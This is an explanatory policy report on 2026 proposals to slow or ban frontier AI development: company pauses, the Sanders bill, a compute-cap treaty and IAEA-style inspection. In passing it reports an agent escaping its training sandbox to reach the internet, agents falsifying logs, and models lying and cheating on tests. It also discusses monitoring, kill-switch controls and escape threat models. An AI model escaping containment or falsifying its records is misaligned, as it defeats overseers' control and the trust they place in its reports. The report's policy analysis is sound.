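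The speed limit would be harder to enforce than a ban on sales, because a government can't easily tell which model wrote a piece of research code. Enforcement would depend on embedded evaluators, which Amodei calls the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The evaluators would also have to judge what counts as improving the next model. Under Anthropic's own version, staff may use a new model for safety and security work during the wait, but a better method of training models to follow instructions could make them both safer and more capable.

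### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit for any model that advances the frontier, which is much shorter than the wait it wants in law. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports several other steps. The company postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 others.

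These are real sacrifices in a business where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei describes the steps as experiments, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put off its largest planned training run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety. By 11 September Astra was available to customers, and demand was so high that OpenAI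 stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

The second pause was wider. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have access to the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack its own system in search of others. The pause ended on 1 October.

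OpenAI's monitoring had detected the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. The company has since changed its procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained in November that training now takes place without live internet access and that the company uses its strongest models to look for ways out. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically. Staff can also halt a research model from a central control system, which cuts off its output within 35 seconds.

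The same document divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The middle stage matters because employees use the model outside its isolated environment, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation during research because it does not think alignment methods are good enough to prevent harm by themselves.

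OpenAI has also said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes the idea from aviation and nuclear power, where a safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The company calls this an aspiration and admits that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

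The two pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most important work for a week or two and restart without losing its competitive position, but not what would happen if a problem took a year to fix. In both cases, OpenAI itself decided what had gone wrong, what would count as a repair and when to resume. Its safety reviews have the same weakness, since an internal group examines the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

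Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second. They called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. According to Parekh, Altman and Brockman did not specify an enforcer, a waiting period or a role for government.

### Would China catch up?

Trump's adviser David Sacks is among those who object that a slowdown would help China. Amodei partly agrees. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he does not want to give up that lead. If every American company adopted Anthropic's six-week delay and Chinese companies kept going at their present speed, the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead.

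By those figures, the extra year or two he hopes for is longer than the entire American lead, so American companies could not take that much time alone and still be ahead. Either China would have to slow down too, or the lead would have to grow.

Amodei would try to widen the American lead with stricter controls on chip exports. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. Chinese companies improve their models partly by training them on the output of better American ones, and may steal American models or methods, so they would have less to copy if the American frontier moved more slowly. This is plausible for companies that follow closely behind. It becomes less plausible as they approach the frontier and do more original research, and nobody knows how much of their progress depends on copying.

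The White House has made some progress on Amodei's third step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which he praised in his November essay. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but neither country has promised to slow its AI development.

### Who gains, and who decides

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but says all his proposals would benefit his company, which was then leading the race and preparing to go public. Karpf suggests Amodei could have delayed the listing if he was so worried. ABC News reported that OpenAI put off its own listing beyond 2026 while it worked on safety.

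Companies sometimes ask for regulation because it will hurt their competitors more. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. A slowdown could help Anthropic in this way, since a leader gains the most if every company keeps its current position. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% after the November announcement, so investors did not expect it to do the company serious harm. The thresholds could also be a serious obstacle for developers of open-weight models, who can't add safeguards after a release.

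But some of Amodei's proposals are odd for a company that wants to capture its regulator. Such companies usually prefer a single weak national law that overrides stricter state laws. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he is otherwise critical. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would also hold back the leader most, because companies further back could carry on.

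The financial motive is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the details. Karpf mainly objects to the AI industry designing its own regulation at all, however decent its leaders are. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. The November outline partly addresses his objection by asking for compulsory rules and a public enforcer, but its thresholds and waiting periods still come from a company that would have to obey them.

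Giving the decision to a government agency would not satisfy everyone either, because the choice between faster medical progress and a lower risk of disaster is not a technical one. In Noema magazine in September, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly, in which members of the public chosen by lot hear from experts and opponents before making recommendations. An assembly would be well suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, and its members would have no shares to protect. It would be much too slow to decide whether a particular training run should stop, so an agency would still have to apply its conclusions.

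### Too little, or too vague

Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic wants to lead in safety so that others copy its standards, but also has to stay near the front in ability, which pushes competitors to go faster. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar complaint about the employees' letter. He pointed out that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is small or very large. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge's safety, he argued, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also disliked the phrase "emerging risks" because it could mean a model that hacks another company or one that replaces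 humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

Soares's bridge is a good analogy for the size of the danger, but it leaves out the competition that makes AI hard to control. A city can close its own bridge, but if one AI company closes, its competitors carry on. Neither Soares nor Amodei believes one company's restraint would be enough. Larsen and Dean take a position between theirs. They think the year their cap might gain is probably not enough to prevent disaster, and would use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

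Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, has a different worry, that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. This lets opponents attack plans that no one has made and supporters promise benefits that no particular rule would bring. He expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, perhaps after another incident, and fears that they will choose a bad one if nobody has prepared a better one. Amodei's second essay, published 12 days later, is more specific than his first, but it still leaves legislators to settle the numbers and definitions that would determine how much anyone has to slow down.

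### Opposition from the White House

In September, ABC News listed Trump's resistance among the main obstacles to a slowdown, along with competition and the pursuit of profit. Parekh summarized the reaction to the first essay as "Washington called it a hoax". The administration does not want to lose its advantage over China. The accord Trump reached with six companies at the end of September supports outside checks but does not require anyone to slow down. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

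The new Democratic majorities can pass a bill in 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing one. They would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Amodei also intends his five principles for state and foreign laws, and California and New York already have laws they could strengthen. Trump has signed an order intended to curb state regulation of AI, so a state that adopted the speed limit might have to defend it in court.

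## Proposals to ban superintelligence

Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow down on the way to superintelligence, but both still expect to build powerful AI. Supporters of a ban think nobody should build superintelligence, at least until scientists know how to control it. Their proposals include a one-sentence petition, a draft treaty with numerical limits, and a bill in the US Congress.

### A petition with two conditions

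The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, two and a half years after its pause letter. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do the work safely and keep control of the result, and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the signatories include five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, also signed.

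Because the Statement sets no deadline, it avoids a weakness of the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause to do work that would take longer. But it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public approves. A petition can leave this open, though a law would have to settle it. Scientific consensus could mean a vote of national academies, a finding in the International AI Safety Report, or the absence of serious dissent. If it means the absence of serious dissent, a few respected sceptics could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Public buy-in is just as unclear, since a referendum in the United States would not show whether people in India, who would face the same danger, approve.

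Dean Ball, who was then at the Foundation for American Innovation and has since joined OpenAI, asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it first, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He thought a ban would therefore need an officially approved institution to build it, which would give the technology to governments that already control armies and police.

Scientists have occasionally answered such a question without running the experiment. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, gives an example in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and went ahead. But they had a good theory of nuclear reactions, and AI researchers have no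 comparable theory of how training produces a model's abilities and aims. Until they have one, the Statement's first condition may be impossible to meet, which would make the ban closer to permanent than its wording suggests.

### A treaty with numbers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that borrows from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a much more detailed draft. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The coalition would eventually include nearly every country.

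The draft's main limits depend on the number of operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Less than 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |

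The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be.

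The head of the coalition's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Either the United States or China could veto an exception. Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking AI chips.

The draft would also ban some research, because a limit on training would soon fail by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After *n* years at that rate, a training run achieves as much as one 3^*n* times larger does today. A run just below the monitoring limit would therefore match one at today's upper limit when

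3^*n* = 10^24 / 10^22 = 100,

which takes about 4.2 years. Anyone could then do without permission what the treaty was meant to forbid. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can complete a run of that size in about a week.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a new training method can begin as a few lines on a whiteboard, and inspectors are much less likely to find those than a data centre. Encryption, which like a training method consists mostly of knowledge, was also hard to control.

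The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had succeeded for years and agreed on which methods work. They might also end if there were a single development project under global monitoring, which is close to the institution Ball predicted. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign such a treaty, and suggest starting with measures that build trust, such as sharing information.

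### The Sanders bill

When Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In March he had introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres. The Senate sent that bill to its commerce committee.

The new bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have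 to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing anything to the public.

The department would be a Cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. Under Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

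Tying the pause to the department is risky. If Congress refused to fund the department, or the Senate refused to confirm its leaders, a temporary pause could last for years without anyone deciding that it should. A president who disliked the pause could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards could not keep up. The announcement says none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is unfair to OpenAI, which two weeks earlier had announced a halt to some of its training.

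Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and "we shouldn’t be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

The bill did not yet have a number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and they will have to introduce it again. Trump, who could veto it, told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

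### Harm that nobody can correct

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made the case for a ban in two articles in 2026. In June, Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argued that testing models before release and controlling exports fall far short of what the danger requires. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. The main argument for a ban is roughly this:

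1. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and most other products improve their rules by learning from accidents.
2. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might never regain it, and there might be no one left to learn from the mistake.
3. Nobody knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, and clear warning signs may come too late.
4. A ban would cost less than the harm it is likely to prevent.
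5. So governments should ban superintelligence before anyone can build it.

The first premise is mostly true. American drug law followed a poisonous medicine, and the FAA followed a mid-air collision. But biologists wrote containment rules for recombinant DNA before anyone got sick, so governments can act early without abandoning familiar methods.

The second premise matters most to the argument. Browne points out that a superintelligence could copy itself, improve itself and resist being switched off, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. After an air crash, investigators can study the wreckage and other aircraft can be repaired, but a superintelligence that had escaped could prevent the investigation. A good record with earlier technologies would therefore be little comfort, although this doesn't show that an escape is likely.

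### Would control fail?

Miotti says "there is no technical solution in sight" for controlling AI systems that are much more capable than people. Engineers train models on huge amounts of data instead of programming their behaviour directly, so even the developers do not know how the models work inside. Scher and colleagues add that current models still lie to users and cheat on tests despite their developers' efforts to stop this. They expect harder problems to appear only once models are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

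Amodei shares some of these worries but believes companies can build powerful AI safely. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can remain in charge by limiting what AI systems may do. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, says many of the worst risks are still speculative. Some AI companies also hope to use AI to research how to control later AI systems.

Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it doesn't prove the plan would fail. For example, a system might help find mistakes in a proof even if nobody would trust it to run a laboratory.

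Experts disagree about whether disaster is likely. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely accidents.

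The argument for a ban is stronger if it rests only on the premise that control might fail. But its supporters then also have to show that a ban would reduce the danger. If careful developers obeyed and reckless ones continued in secret, people who cared less about safety might build the first superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

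### Warnings that come too late

The attack on Hugging Face seems to weaken the claim that nobody will get a useful warning. It showed how AI agents can misbehave but caused no catastrophe, and it led OpenAI to pause some training and California to reconsider its rules.

Miotti draws the opposite lesson, that governments have already had one warning and should not need another. Sanders's office notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A more capable group of agents might do irreversible damage in that time, or hide its activities better.

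Scher and colleagues also argue that a ban gets harder to enforce once a dangerous model exists. Before then, governments only have to prevent large training runs. Afterwards, they also have to stop people from running the model, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A model that can do AI research might also find more efficient training methods, which would weaken the limits on new models. They therefore want development to stop well before superintelligence, while the danger is still uncertain.

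This is the best argument for acting early, but its strength depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear. If they grow gradually and testers can measure them, governments could set a limit and stop development when a model approached it. That plan could fail if the abilities appear suddenly or a model can hide them during tests. Evaluators have found both gradual improvement and surprises, so the evidence doesn't yet rule out either possibility.

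### Writing the definition

A crime that can carry a 20-year prison sentence needs a clear definition. The three proposals define superintelligence differently, and Sanders and Casar changed their definition in September.

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | AI with such superhuman abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
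| Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so; or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Their bill of 23 September, as described by Stan | AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The 3 September wording was so broad that a prosecutor could have argued that Astra, which OpenAI released that day, was already illegal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals people at most cognitive work. The later version is narrower, but a court would still have to decide which tasks count towards "most domains or tasks" and which humans to compare the AI with.

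The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Read literally, this could cover models already in use, since the OpenAI agents falsified their logs in July and many chatbots can tell a convincing lie if a user asks. The department could pursue only serious cases, but companies would then depend on its discretion. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid.

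No one can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, so Scher and colleagues would have the treaty treat anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. This makes the rule much easier to enforce, just as a speed limit is easier to enforce than a rule that requires police to prove a particular driver was dangerous. However, it also bans many harmless models and may miss a small, dangerous one.

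Another bill in Congress, S. 2938 from 2025, defines superintelligence to include long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. Requiring both would exclude a superhuman program that only answers questions, but regulators would still need tests for each. Lawmakers can define superintelligence well enough to state the purpose of a ban, but the rule companies must follow will probably need a numerical threshold or a list of tests.

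### What people would give up

ITIF argues that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower prices because of predictions about what AI might become. It also says the bill would give China an advantage without removing the danger.

Supporters reply that a ban would not affect most useful AI. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too is excited about medical breakthroughs. Under the treaty, people could keep using current models, and its exceptions could cover a specialised program for designing drugs. This reply is convincing for narrow tools but less so for general-purpose models, which scientists increasingly use for tasks ranging from reading papers to planning experiments. If the next such model would have helped to cure a disease, a long halt would lead to deaths that an exception for medical software would not prevent.

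A halt lasting decades would therefore need very strong reasons. The threshold calculation for early action is of little use when society couldn't recover from the loss. People who think superintelligence could end human history can reasonably accept large sacrifices to prevent it, while those who consider that outcome extremely unlikely have more reason to worry about the patients a halt would harm.

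A treaty might also threaten freedom, since governments could misuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the current race is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Public oversight and narrow powers would help, although authoritarian members of the coalition would have little reason to accept either at home.

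### Human cloning

The 2023 pause letter cited human cloning as proof that society can stop a dangerous technology. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. The Council of Europe adopted a ban that binds the countries that join it, and in 2005 the United Nations approved a non-binding declaration. The United States still has no federal law banning reproductive cloning, but no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

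The restraint on human cloning is weaker evidence that a ban on superintelligence would work than it seems, because few people had much to gain from cloning. Cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, parents have safer ways to have children, and cloning a child offers no military advantage. Superintelligence, by contrast, could be worth trillions of dollars to a company that believed it could control the technology.

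Heritable gene editing, another of the letter's examples, shows how a single person can break such a rule. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court jailed him for three years, and most scientists condemned him, but the girls had already been born. Punishing one offender can deter the next, but that is no help if the first offence is catastrophic.

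### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons and has more than 180 member states, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

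One of the treaty's most important members violated it on an enormous scale for nearly 20 years. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove it. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described much of the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation.

The treaty still made biological weapons less acceptable, and most countries never built large arsenals. But partial success would not be enough for superintelligence if a single violation could be fatal. The Soviet case is therefore a strong argument for checking compliance instead of trusting countries that sign.

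The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors and a much better record. Its members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared and, according to Scher and colleagues, have verifiably destroyed most of the 97 production facilities they declared. However, Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013. The treaty lets the ordinary chemical industry continue, much as an AI treaty would allow specialised tools.

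Another difference is that governments outlawed chemical weapons after seeing what gas had done in the First World War, whereas supporters of an AI ban want to act before a disaster. A better precedent for acting first is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, which came before any army had used them widely. But few generals thought they needed such lasers. Scher and colleagues also point out that the treaty doesn't forbid testing them or try to prevent anyone from making one by accident.

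*The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) uses a different example, the 1987 agreement that stopped the destruction of the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase down the chemicals responsible and later made the treaty stricter. It worked partly because manufacturers could develop substitute chemicals for refrigerators and spray cans. Supporters of a ban offer narrow AI tools as a substitute for superintelligence, but a company that hopes to automate all cognitive work is unlikely to accept them as equivalent.

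Miotti and Browne argue that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. They are right, but leaders may not believe that they would lose control. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", though he now uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI. A government that thinks it can win the race has a strong reason to cheat on a ban. The precedents suggest that a ban would be much easier to agree on if leaders first came to see the danger as Miotti does.

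### What the public thinks

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it launched the Statement. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% combined people who thought superhuman AI should wait until someone had proved it safe and controllable with people who thought nobody should ever develop it, so fewer than 64% wanted a permanent ban.

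The institute campaigns for the policy it asked about, so an independent survey would be more convincing. It is also easy to agree that a dangerous product should be safe before anyone builds it. The answer doesn't show how many people would still support a ban if it delayed a cancer treatment, lowered the value of their pensions or required inspections in every large data centre.

Other polls measure worries that have little to do with superintelligence. A recent survey by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and the University of Chicago found 53% of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. People with this concern may want fewer data centres without having an opinion about machines that escape human control.

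The institute's poll is more useful for judging the Statement's second condition, which requires public support for building superintelligence. Only 5% favoured continuing as before, so the condition was far from being met in the United States.

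## An international agency on the model of nuclear inspection

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly 20 years, and nobody had the right to inspect its laboratories. An international limit on AI, whether a ban or a slower pace, would face the same problem, which is why many people want an agency to check that countries comply. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

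### How nuclear inspection works

The inspections rest on a bargain made in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but had to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty also forbids members to export nuclear material to countries other than the five unless the IAEA can monitor it there.

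A country starts by declaring all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. It then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does for its stock, and inspectors check them with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 300 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If inspectors find only 390 kg, the missing 10 kg is serious, because the IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb.

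But no plant measures its material perfectly. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, even if no one has stolen any. So besides checking the accounts, inspectors take samples, seal containers and install cameras wherever someone might remove material.

If a country can't explain a discrepancy or refuses access, the agency's director general reports to a board of 35 governments. The agency can't punish the country, but the board can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

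Those five are also the countries the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. They don't have to accept inspections, though all of them have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. An AI agency could not copy this exemption, because the United States and China, which build the most capable models, are the countries it would most need to inspect.

### A slow start and a secret programme

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, and it began work in 1957. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model agreement for full inspections came in the early 1970s. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, finds this encouraging because an AI agency could also start small. But AI is changing much faster than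 nuclear power did, and anyone who expects superintelligence soon would consider more than a decade far too long to wait for full inspections.

Even full inspections could miss a bomb programme that a country did not declare. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers to search. They discovered that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had not entered.

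In 1997, six years after the discovery, the agency's board approved a reform called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, the factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles that reveal undeclared work. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it does not bind the others.

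An AI inspector who visited only declared data centres would be in the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha, so the agency would need a way to find undeclared ones.

### What the AI proposals would copy

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argued for an International AI Agency in 2021. He wanted to adapt the nuclear bargain so that countries would share the benefits of AI in return for a promise not to turn it into a weapon. In April 2023, Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called for an agency in The Economist. They proposed a neutral non-profit in which governments, companies and universities would work out rules and develop technical remedies.

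Later that year Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organisation modelled on the oversight of civil aviation. National authorities certify aircraft, and a UN body, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits whether those authorities are doing their job. After an audit found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The AI organisation would similarly certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and would not sell that country the chips to build more AI.

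Belfield proposes four institutions that would support each other:

1. Each country regulates its own frontier developers and may eventually require approval before a large training run.
2. An International AI Agency sets common standards, monitors companies and data centres, and helps other countries benefit from AI.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency finds compliant.
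4. The United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in partnership with companies and at well-protected sites.

The chips agreement would do for the AI agency what the NPT does for the IAEA. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access to chips would work because each generation goes out of date within a few years, so a country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. The supply is also concentrated. Each type of nuclear equipment under international export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making an AI chip can be done by only one to three companies.

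These plans differ because their authors copy institutions that do different jobs.

| Job | Precedent | AI proposal | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites | IAEA | Chesterman's agency; Belfield's agency | Rivals who suspect each other of cheating |
| Certifying national regulators | International Civil Aviation Organization | Trager and co-authors' organisation | Many countries that want the same rules for commercial AI |
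| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Belfield's allied project; part of Marcus and Reuel's agency | Safety research that helps everyone |
| Assessing the science | The UN's climate panel | The UN's scientific panel on AI | Governments that disagree about the facts |

Certification works in aviation because almost every government wants its own airlines to be safe. It would work less well against a government that was secretly building a dangerous model, because that government would also control the regulator being audited. Outsiders would have to inspect the data centres directly to detect such a project.

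At CERN, governments share particle accelerators that none of them would want to pay for alone, and the physicists publish their results. This arrangement is a good template for research on how to control AI but a poor one for building the most powerful AI system, because the partners would have to keep that system secret. China might also see a project limited to the United States and its allies as a weapons programme.

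Belfield's plan also gives the United States no reason to let inspectors in, because the reward is chips, which it already has. Chips are a good reward for a country that lacks them, as reactors were in the 1960s. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, partly because the United States and its allies worry about Chinese spying. Such an agency could still raise standards among its members, but it could not reassure the United States and China about each other.

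### Three objections

Belfield answers three common criticisms of an "IAEA for AI". One is that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that the most important governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations will produce evidence on the points still in dispute.

He was right that more evidence would come. Models have since shown a serious ability to hack, and agents have broken out of a test. But the American government still opposes international rules, so governments that agree about a danger may still disagree about the remedy. Evidence that a technology is powerful may even lead a government to try harder to get it first.

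Other critics say that inspectors can count uranium but not software. Belfield replies that a finished model may be intangible, but training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He compares it to enriching uranium, which also needs a large plant that inspectors can watch. By his figures, a training run in 2030 could be 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

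Inspecting data centres is a good way to regulate the training of AI models, but not what happens afterwards. Once someone steals or publishes a model's weights, monitoring the data centre where it was trained does not stop others from using it. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium. Inspectors can wipe a wall with a cloth and find traces of enrichment months later, but a training run leaves no such traces.

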